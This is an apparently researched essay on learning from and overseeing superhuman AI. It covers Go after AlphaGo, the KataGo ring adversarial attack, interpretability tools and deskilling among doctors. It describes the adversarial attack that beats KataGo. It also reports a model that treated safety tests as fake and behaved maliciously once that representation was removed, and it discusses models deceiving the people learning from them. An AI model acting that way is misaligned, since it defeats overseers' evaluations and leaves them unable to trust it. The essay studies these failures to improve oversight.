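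Scores changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not already in the database, and they counted earlier moves as more novel. After AlphaGo these moves came earlier, even though they should come later as the database grows and contains more sequences.

The two changes were connected. Before AlphaGo, the move that broke with precedent was on average about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was about 0.09 points worse. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so losing 0.6 points less on each adds up to 18 points over the opening. Opponents have improved too, so the gain does not show up in a professional's results.

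Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether memorizing the program's moves could explain this improvement. The improvement remained when they excluded the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, although 99 per cent of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players also responded better just after an opponent had deviated from the program's preferred line, when a memorized sequence would no longer apply.

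These tests rule out the crudest kind of copying but are less good at ruling out the copying of local patterns. Go players learn standard sequences for a corner of the board, called *joseki*, which can appear in positions that are otherwise new. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives an example of two games, from 1916 and 2017, that diverge after three moves and later contain the same five-move sequence. A professional who had memorized a program's improved joseki could therefore play better at move 30 in a position nobody had seen before. To test whether the new moves had come from programs, Shin and colleagues also added 600,000 program moves to the historical record, or about 10,000 games at 60 moves each, and the rise in novelty remained. However, this is a small sample of what professionals could have seen on their own computers.

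The index has the same limitation for oversight as the grandmasters' scores in the chess study. KataGo supplies both the recommended move and the estimate of how much worse the human's move is, so the index cannot show whether players have also picked up KataGo's mistakes.

### Who gained, and whether play became uniform

Comparing the years before and after 2016 cannot separate the programs' effect from everything else that changed. An earlier study by Shin and others provides better evidence because it included Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software. According to *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), these players did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service may also have reduced their practice, but the contrast makes it hard to attribute the improvement to a general trend in Go.

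The gains also varied among players with access. Choi and colleagues, whose results the same review summarizes, found that younger players improved considerably more than older ones and that the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. The programs remained far ahead. Beheim notes that no human has exceeded 3,900 on the Elo scale, while DeepMind measured AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught successor to AlphaGo, at 5,185. Taken at face value, that gap means the best human would win about one game in 1,600.

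Beheim's study covers 118,348 games played between humans from 1600 to 2024. He looked mainly at the first two moves, which largely determine what kind of opening follows, and measured diversity as an effective number of openings. This number would be ten if players used ten openings equally often, and close to one if they almost always used the same opening. The database contains 256 different two-move openings, but eight of them account for 90 per cent of games, and the effective number is 11.1.

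By this measure, diversity reached its lowest point in 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose moderately after 2016. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but in recent years it has changed no faster than before AlphaGo. Players developed no major new family of openings. Within one popular family, in which the players begin in adjacent corners, the variety of continuations shrank. Beheim points out that self-taught programs arrived at many openings that humans already used, so people had less to change than Ke Jie implied.

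However, the first two moves are a coarse measure, because players can vary their openings while matching the program's moves nearly everywhere else. Brinkmann and colleagues cite work that used an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero to analyze human games from the past 300 years. The players' moves matched the algorithm's increasingly often over that period, with a steep rise from 2017.

Everyone in these studies learned from the programs' outputs, without inspecting their internals. Methods that do inspect them, like the concept search in AlphaZero, therefore have to improve on what Go players learned from outputs alone. Inspection might speed up learning by grouping positions that depend on the same idea, though this wasn't tested in the chess study. It might also reveal gaps in what a program has learned, like the one found in KataGo, which a player could hardly discover by studying the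 program's best moves.

### The ring that KataGo could not see

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a program that played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Their first adversary exploited a technicality about when a game ends, and a simple rule stopped it. The second exploited a real weakness in KataGo's play by getting it to build a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

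When KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which the team estimates makes it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. The adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The adversary itself plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it.

People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine stones, a head start with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Others have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

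KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after it was retrained. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they built a new program with a transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network. The table gives the results of ring attacks. The researchers retrained the attacker against each defended program.

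| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
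| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but none removed the weakness. One newly trained adversary beat the nine-round version in 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that choose moves as it does.

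The attacks varied in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. These differences are subtle to a human and do not make the attack harder for a human to resist, but a defended KataGo that coped with one version would still lose to the next. Tseng and colleagues write that people can easily teach novices the defence, so a beginner can learn to resist attacks that still beat a superhuman program.

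### Why the experts missed it

Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool since 2019. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. The experts knew enough to find them, since recognizing a ring of stones in danger is elementary, but they seem to have had no reason to look.

One likely explanation is that these positions almost never arise in serious play. The adversary reaches them through moves that lose to amateurs, and nobody who studies a program to become stronger spends time on bad moves. KataGo's training games left out such positions for a similar reason. A decade of study by the world's best players therefore tested the program thoroughly on ordinary positions but hardly at all on others.

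The way players use analysis software may have contributed. When professionals disagree with the program, they sensibly assume they are wrong and use the review to find out why. A player who saw an endangered ring next to an estimate of 99 per cent might well have looked for a hidden defence. Deferring to the program is nearly always right, so the habit is hard to drop in the rare case where the program has blundered.

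Wang's team inspected KataGo's network by comparing its activations on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one position and left it broken in the other. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few groups differed strongly in layer 26, and training on attack positions had changed the same groups. This is a useful lead for a repair, but the researchers had to know about the attack before they could choose which positions to compare.

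Methods for extracting knowledge would probably have missed the ring as well. In Schut and colleagues' notation, it belongs to H−M, what people know and the machine does not. Their concept search looks for ideas that explain the plans a program chooses, so it cannot find an idea the program lacks. A researcher could test for a missing idea with a probe, but would first have to suspect that it was missing.

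### Inherited errors

One objection to learning from AI is that people may pick up its blind spots along with its insights, and so become worse at catching the errors they are there to catch. The players who could see the danger to KataGo's ring had mostly learned to judge such groups from human teachers and their own games. A generation that learned from KataGo's estimates might not see it. There seems to be no study of whether this has happened in Go.

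Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied a related effect in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, using a mathematical model, experiments and simulations. In their experiments, people who received advice from an AI became more accurate individually, but their choices converged and their *unique human knowledge*, what people know and an AI does not, declined. The team then used the experimental data to simulate groups that pool their judgements, and found that groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. Pooling works because people can outvote someone who makes a mistake they did not make, and this fails when everyone has taken the same mistake from the same adviser.

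The people in this study had an AI advising them, which is different from learning a field from an AI and then judging alone. Advice can change a person's answer without changing what they know, so the result supports the objection only indirectly. However, a lesson that changes what people know could make the convergence harder to undo.

A worked example shows how much convergence could matter. Suppose an AI system and an expert answer the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether a group of stones will survive. The expert answers before seeing the system's answer and raises an objection whenever the two differ. With only two possible answers, the expert catches an AI error whenever the expert is right. Let *a* be the AI's error rate, *h* the expert's, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors, which is zero if they err independently and positive if they tend to err on the same questions.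 The chance that both are wrong is

*ah* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*h*(1 − *h*)).

Dividing this by *a* gives the share of the AI's errors that the expert also makes. The expert catches the rest:

share caught = 1 − *h* − *ρ*√(*h*(1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)/*a*).

Say the AI errs in 5 per cent of cases and the expert, independently, in 20 per cent. The last term is zero, and the expert catches 80 per cent of the AI's errors. The expert then trains with the AI, which halves the expert's error rate to 10 per cent but gives the errors a correlation of 0.2. The last term becomes 0.2 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.95/0.05), or about 0.26, and the share caught falls to 1 − 0.10 − 0.26, about 64 per cent. In 1,000 cases, the numbers are roughly these:

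| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 32 |
| Correct AI answers rejected, out of 950 | 190 | 82 |

The training makes the expert better at the task and less likely to reject good answers, but eight more of the AI's errors get through. The choice of overseer depends on what happens after an objection. Neither expert should just overrule the AI, since both make more mistakes than it does. If each disagreement goes to a slower, more reliable check, the untrained expert leaves fewer errors but requires about twice as many checks. An organization that can't carry out 230 checks per 1,000 cases might reasonably prefer the trained expert.

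A correlation above about 0.08 makes the trained expert catch fewer errors than the untrained one. At about 0.69, the highest value possible with these error rates, the expert repeats every one of the AI's mistakes but still answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, so an exam on ordinary cases would not reveal the problem. As the AI improves, the same correlation makes the expert miss a larger share of its errors. If the AI's error rate fell to 1 per cent and the other figures stayed the same, the expert would catch only about 30 per cent of its errors. These inputs are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the correlation for Go players before and after they trained with programs.

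Other research supports the premise that differences between the judges are valuable. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) reports that a team of humans and machines can outperform each of its members if the members find different cases difficult and their confidence is a good guide to whether they are right. The example also makes the expert's task easier by hiding the AI's answer, which in practice people often see before making their own judgement. Berger and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that combining independent human and AI judgements worked better than giving people the AI's advice, because people could not distinguish correct from incorrect advice well enough.

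### Teaching the failures as well

Defenders of extraction can reply that a course for overseers could also teach the system's known failures. Go is evidence that this can work, since Pelrine learned the ring attack from game records and beginners can learn the defence. In the formula, such lessons reduce the expert's errors on cases where the AI errs, which lowers the correlation and could make it negative. If half of the AI's errors were of kinds the expert had learned to recognize every time, and the expert still caught 64 per cent of the others, the total would be 82 per cent, slightly more than before any training.

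People may also learn more from such a lesson than the program does. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo on successive versions of the ring, but it kept losing to new ones, while a person who understands why a ring is in danger can recognize the danger whatever the ring's shape. Teaching from several programs to avoid one program's blind spots would have helped much less here, because the other leading programs shared the weakness.

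The reply covers only known failures. While testing KataGo's defences, Tseng and colleagues discovered a different attack, in which the program needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps, and a lesson about rings would not have prepared anyone for it. Developers also try to repair known failures, and where they succeed, the remaining errors are increasingly ones that no course has covered.

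Somebody therefore has to keep searching for new failures, and in Go the search required training another program. Training Wang and colleagues' ring adversary took about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, roughly 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary could learn only because every game of Go ends with a score, which showed that KataGo had lost a game it had rated as almost certainly won.

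## Language models: how much can be extracted and taught

Language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are harder to learn from than game programs. They learned mainly from human writing, so most of what they contain is probably familiar to someone, and researchers have no database of human knowledge for checking whether an idea is new. Their answers also seldom end in a score, as a game of Go does, so a confident mistake can go unnoticed. However, researchers can not only inspect the network, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero, but also ask the model to explain what it has learned.

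### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers that its layers update in turn. Trying to read the network by working out what each neuron stands for mostly fails, because single neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, describes the leading explanation, *superposition*. This is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons.

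For example, three concepts could share two neurons if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. An activation of (2, 0) then means that the first concept is present with strength 2. If all three concepts are equally present, they cancel out to (0, 0), so the arrangement works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover these directions. It is a small network with two layers. The first turns the model's activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers, and the second uses that list to produce a reconstruction, x̂. Training minimizes

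‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty on the active entries in the long list),

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most entries at zero. Each entry is a *feature*. To find out what a feature represents, researchers usually look at the passages that activate it most strongly and see what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues warn that people may read familiar ideas into a feature when the model is using an unfamiliar one. That bias is especially damaging for anyone looking for machine-only knowledge.

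Researchers measure coverage by replacing the model's activations with the reconstructed ones and seeing how much worse it predicts text. When a team did this to GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute. This is discouraging for extraction, because anything GPT-4 could teach people that a much weaker model could not probably comes from the other 90 per cent of the compute. However, the measure does not show which abilities were lost, so the most valuable knowledge may have survived.

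A larger autoencoder makes smaller errors, but it takes more compute to train, and in the extreme it would assign one feature to each example. The original activations predict much of the errors' direction and size, which suggests that the method misses some kinds of structure altogether. The features it finds also depend on the text used to train it. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts have one, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the language model lacks the concept.

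### Tracing a computation

Like probes, features do not show how a model uses the information it holds. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced a way to trace the steps behind a single output. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and blocks of neurons, which process it at each position. The researchers trained a network of sparse features to imitate the blocks of neurons, then replaced the blocks with it. When they hold the attention patterns fixed in this *replacement model*, the separate influences on each feature add together, so they can draw a graph of which features contributed to which others and to the output.

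In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from the words Digital, Analytics and Group to features for producing each word's first letter in the right place. Paths from those features lead to a feature for producing "DAG". Other features represent being partway through an acronym.

The team measured coverage on an 18-layer model, using 10 million features. The replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts, after the team excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. To study a single prompt, the team adds corrections that make the two models' outputs match exactly. These corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained.

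Two scores measure how much the features explain. The completeness score was 0.80, meaning that about four-fifths of the input to the important nodes came from features or the text rather than from error nodes. The replacement score, which counts only influence that can be traced through features all the way back to the text, was 0.61. Compounding losses would produce roughly this difference, since paths in these graphs averaged 2.3 steps and losing a fifth at each step would leave about 60 per cent. At that rate, about a quarter would remain after six steps, so the method may explain less of longer chains of reasoning.

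A complete graph can also be wrong, because the replacement model may reach the same output as the original model by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features and comparing the effects in the two models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model.

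Some of the gaps are in steps that a student would want explained. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this to a feature that marks B as the correct answer but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step depends on attention, which the method takes as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

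Tracing can also fail on unusual inputs. When the team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. KataGo's weakness also lay in unusual positions, so a method that works best on typical inputs may be least useful on the inputs where an overseer most needs it.

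Each graph also explains only one prompt. *Indirect object identification* is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examined this task in three language models and found that the circuit responsible changed systematically with the structure of the prompt. Prompts fell into groups with similar circuits, so a student might not have to learn a separate circuit for every prompt, but a lesson based on one example could still mislead.

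### Reading what a model could say

A newer method examines the part of a model's activity that the model can put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculated how a small change to the activations in one layer affects the model's final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to capture a general tendency to produce certain words rather than the effect of any one context. They call this tool the *Jacobian lens*, after the matrix of derivatives it uses. Applied to a particular activation, it gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce.

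The lens can reveal steps that never appear in the output. The team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the copying, the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". On other prompts, it revealed a bug in code the model was reading and the function of a protein given as a raw sequence.

To test whether the model uses what these words reflect, the researchers asked it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer component of the activation with the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, these swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

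The team then split the model's fuller representation of each concept into the part the lens can express and the remainder. The expressible part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. Swapping that part alone succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder succeeded in 5 per cent. Most of a concept's representation therefore seems to have little direct effect on what the model can report about it, which limits what anyone can learn by asking the model.

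Variation in activations is not a measure of knowledge, so this does not mean that 93 per cent of a model's knowledge is out of reach. The expressible part also matters a great deal for reasoning. When the researchers suppressed it, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex problems. Good questions can make more of what the model knows expressible. When the model continued a passage that called for an adjective, it produced one, but no word for "adjective" appeared in the lens. The label did appear when the researchers asked what part of speech would come next, though they already knew what to ask about.

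The lens is less useful for finding machine-only knowledge, because it describes activations using tokens already in the model's vocabulary. Its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, although extensions can handle phrases. An idea that people have no word for would appear at best as a few loosely related words.

### What is missing for microscope AI

Most of these results concern how a model does things that people can already do. From the acronym graph, for example, a reader learns about the model but nothing about acronyms. Knowing how the model works may be enough for auditing, but experts who hope to keep up with a system need to learn about the field it works in.

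Some methods that machines learn are new to people but still understandable. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a cycle, like hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add 9 and 5, then subtract 12. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, in effect treating numbers as rotations, and researchers understood this only after examining its internal workings. The task was simple enough that they knew the right answer in every case, which helped them check their explanation.

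The review says early versions of microscope AI are already possible. It cites the AlphaZero study and a network trained on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions, which researchers used to study how facial features affect judgments. The main obstacle it identifies is that few scientists know machine learning, interpretability and their own field well enough to recognize an important new pattern. The review expresses hope that automation will make the tools more accessible.

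At a more basic level, researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature. Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations rather than the mechanisms that produce them. They also treat a model's concepts as a loose collection, although the arrangement of features relative to one another seems to carry meaning. That arrangement may matter to students, since learning a subject includes learning how its ideas are connected.

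Even with perfect tools, someone would have to choose what to teach. The largest set of features that Ameisen's team trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million. If a filter removed 97.6 per cent of them, as the teachability test did in chess, 720,000 would remain. Studying ten a day would take about 200 years. Most would be familiar or trivial, so the list worth teaching might be short, but nobody has a reliable way to identify it.

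### Asking the model to teach

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes *agentic interpretability*, in which a language model helps a person understand it through conversation. The model keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and it offers explanations without waiting for the right question.

Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, and her co-authors draw their educational argument from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone but can manage with guidance. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then set suitable puzzles and answer questions. The grandmasters in the actual study didn't have tailored puzzles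 or anyone to question.

This position paper uses hypothetical examples and reports no experiment on people. It acknowledges that a conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model, since it covers only what comes up. It also notes that every learner has a different conversation, which makes results hard to reproduce and leaves no common document for experts to criticize. The paper suggests having the model write a summary at the end, which would help, but the summary could have the same omissions as the conversation.

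A bigger difficulty is that a model may be unable to explain its own behavior accurately. Kim and colleagues compare such a model to a native speaker, who produces grammatical sentences but often cannot explain the rules. The Jacobian lens results give this comparison some support, because the model chose an adjective without representing the category in a form it could report. In such cases, the model's fluent explanation may be a plausible guess.

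The method also relies on the model to cooperate. Kim and colleagues concede that conversation may be the wrong tool if a model deliberately misleads its student, and for high-stakes safety work they recommend methods that inspect the network. They also suggest combining conversation with inspection, which they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would suppress or amplify parts of the network while the model explains what has changed, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence the researchers can see. This should make deception harder, but only if the researchers can interpret the evidence, and the coverage figures suggest that they often could not.

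The proposed evaluation tests whether the learner can predict the model's judgements on new examples. For instance, after a discussion with a model that prefers flowery language, the learner would try to predict how it will rate answers they did not discuss. Where there is no ground truth, researchers could instead measure task performance, such as a chess player's rating.

Predicting a model's output is a better test for overseers than the test in the chess study, because it can reward people for knowing when the model will be wrong. But an average score could hide this knowledge. Say a model rates 100 answers and gets 90 right, overrating the other ten because of their style. A person who judges every answer correctly but knows nothing about the model will correctly predict 90 ratings. A person who has also learned the model's weakness could predict all 100. Their scores differ by only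 ten points, but those ten cases are all of the model's errors, so evaluators should report them separately.

### New words for machine concepts

If existing words don't fit what models have learned, people can invent new ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that humans and machines divide up the world differently even where they seem to share a concept. A network's notion of a "good" answer overlaps with the human one but differs from it, and using the same word for both can lead people to overlook the difference. Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept its own name, good_M.

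One method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. Researchers used it to train one word that controls the length of answers, another that makes them more varied, and a third for good_M, which they used to explore what kinds of answers the model rates highly.

They anticipate the objection that ordinary language can describe anything, given enough words. They reply that a short word can combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse", while a paragraph of description can't. They answer those who would rather have a full map of the network's circuits by pointing out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not properly understand it.

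They also acknowledge that naming a concept does not explain it. A name might have helped AlphaZero's students discuss their puzzles with other players, but they would not have learned from it when to retreat the queen. Work on the method has mostly shown that people can use new words to control a model. It has not yet shown that they can learn an unfamiliar idea from such a word.

A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), shows one way explanations can go wrong. Researchers trained a new word that made Gemma 3, a small Google model, answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms. One suggestion was "lack", which influences the model's behaviour but which few people would read as a request for brevity. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*. A student who took the suggestion at face value would misunderstand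 the concept, even though every word of the explanation was familiar.

### What people have learned so far

No published experiment seems to have used a language model's internals, or conversation with the model, to teach people something no human knew and then measured what they learned. The closest studies teach material that other people already understand.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested explanations for finding faults in electrical circuits. The best strategy is to run the test that narrows down the possibilities most. With eight possible locations for a fault, a test that splits them four and four always rules out four, while one that splits them one and seven may rule out only one. A program learned the strategy as formal rules, and language models turned the rules into plain English and scored the candidate explanations. Participants learned by themselves, from the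 generated explanations, or from short explanations by human experts, and then faced two related kinds of problem. The researchers concluded that the generated explanations are not yet good enough to teach the strategy. Since language models had scored those explanations, this is a reason for caution about Kim and colleagues' suggestion that language models could stand in for human learners while a method is in development.

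Teaching with language models has gone better in school lessons. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms where some students got help from LearnLM, a Google model whose messages a human tutor could edit or override. These students answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2 per cent of the time, against 60.7 per cent for students helped by a human tutor alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap (61.1 to 71.2 and 55.8 to 65.4), so the advantage may be small or absent. The tutors also knew the subject and could correct the model, which would be harder if only the model had the knowledge.

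Language models may be more immediately useful for preserving what human experts know. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models could infer unspoken know-how from records of experts' behaviour. The resulting advice improved decisions and narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than the experts' own explanations did. This might save some of the battery chemist's unpublished knowledge if someone records what she does, but it would not show her what the machine has learned.

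*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) presents evidence that people can retain and pass on a counterintuitive strategy found by a machine. The experiment used chains of participants in which each generation could learn from the one before, and some chains began with an AI. Participants also had to write down their strategy, which helps to separate those who understood it from those who copied it. The task was a small puzzle about networks, where people could practise and see how well a strategy worked.

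Feedback may be crucial. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments to see when people working with an AI do better than either would alone. Explanations from the AI were associated with better joint results in studies that also told people whether their answers were right, and with worse results in studies that did not. Other differences between the studies might explain this, but it fits Bainbridge's emphasis on feedback. In many fields where people want to use language models, they find out late or never whether an answer was right.

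### As models become more capable

Hewitt and colleagues use a different argument to reach a conclusion similar to Olah's, that models become easier to interpret until they reach about human level and harder after that. They accept that the gap between human and machine concepts may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up, but they expect it to widen as machines overtake people.

The evidence from language models does not settle this. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at holding a concept in the expressible part of their activity when told to, which is consistent with the rising part of the curve. But their result measures a model's control over familiar concepts and is weak evidence about how readable the rest of the network is. A proper test would apply the same tools, with the same relative budget, to models of increasing ability and compare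 how much of each model the tools cover.

It is also hard to say when a language model has reached "human level". Sharkey and colleagues note that a model 1 per cent the size of GPT-3 already beats people at predicting the next token, the task language models are trained on. A model can therefore be above human level at one task and below it at another, and its readability may vary in the same way. If so, experts would have the most trouble understanding the model in the areas where it could teach them the most.

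Hubinger thought that a reader with AI assistance might keep up, and researchers have begun to build tools for such readers. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes statistical models designed for AI agents, rather than people, to interpret. The agents' scores on the interpretability tests correlated with better performance on later tasks, but the researchers leave to future studies whether people can read the results too.

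If they can't, Hubinger could be right about interpretability and human understanding could still decline. An AI assistant might interpret an advanced model accurately and warn people about a fault, but they would have to take its word for it. To preserve expertise, the assistant would also have to teach people what it found, which would raise all the difficulties of agentic interpretability again.

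### The dispute over practical value

The first reason to persist is that an AI that outperforms every human-designed tool in a field must represent something people don't yet know. Sharkey and colleagues add that researchers can record every activation in an artificial network and change any part of it, which they will never be able to do with a living brain. Researchers have also begun to share their tools. According to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts such tools, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire and other groups have worked together to replicate and extend circuit tracing.

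Auditing provides the strongest recent evidence of practical value. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a model that had learned to write malicious code and found the words "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", indicating that the model represented the scenario as a test. When the team removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had behaved well before. An overseer who saw only the original answers would have had no reason to worry. However, researchers had planted the fault in the malicious coder, and a planted fault is easier to find than one nobody suspects.

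Critics reply that interpretability has produced few tools that make leading systems safer in practice. Sharkey and colleagues, who include many of the field's leading researchers, largely accept this. They wrote in early 2025 that developers still generally trained, tested and debugged their models without relying on an understanding of the internals. Some critics also complain that researchers compare interpretability methods only with one another and leave out simpler alternatives. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that the field treats interpretability as the problem to solve, when it is one possible way to make systems fair or safe and there may be others that involve no interpretation.

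Sharkey and colleagues answer that a method can be worth developing before it beats the alternatives, particularly if it performs nearly as well and has other advantages. Krishnan's argument is also somewhat weaker when the aim is to preserve human expertise, because a better-behaved model does not teach a chemist anything, even if it can substitute for an explanation when good behaviour is the only goal.

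As in Go, however, experts could learn by studying the system's answers. No study of language models has yet tested whether inspection or tutoring would teach them more than this in the same time.

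## Medicine: skill without the AI, and judgement when it is wrong

Grandmasters and Go professionals still choose their own moves in games against people, but some doctors now share their daily work with an AI. Medicine therefore lets us examine the third and fourth steps of the argument: whether experts keep their skill while the system is in use, and whether that skill lets them catch its errors. Most of the evidence comes from two visual tasks, searching the bowel for growths and reading mammograms.

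In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths while slowly withdrawing it. Some growths are *adenomas*, which are benign but can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. Detection software marks anything in the camera's video that resembles a growth, and the doctor decides whether each marked spot is one and what to do about it.

Doctors cannot count the adenomas they miss. Hospitals therefore use the *adenoma detection rate*, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The measure is crude because finding more than one adenoma in the same examination does not raise it, and because it depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on how carefully the doctor looks.

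### Experienced doctors in Poland

From late 2021, four Polish centres ran AI detection software on some days and switched it off on others, as part of a randomized trial. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors got used to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

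Before the software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the team adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding one were 31 per cent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

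The doctors do not seem to have missed more of the most dangerous growths. They found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and eight cancers compared with six. Shazia Siddique, a University of Pennsylvania physician interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, explains that cancers and large polyps are easier to see than small ones.

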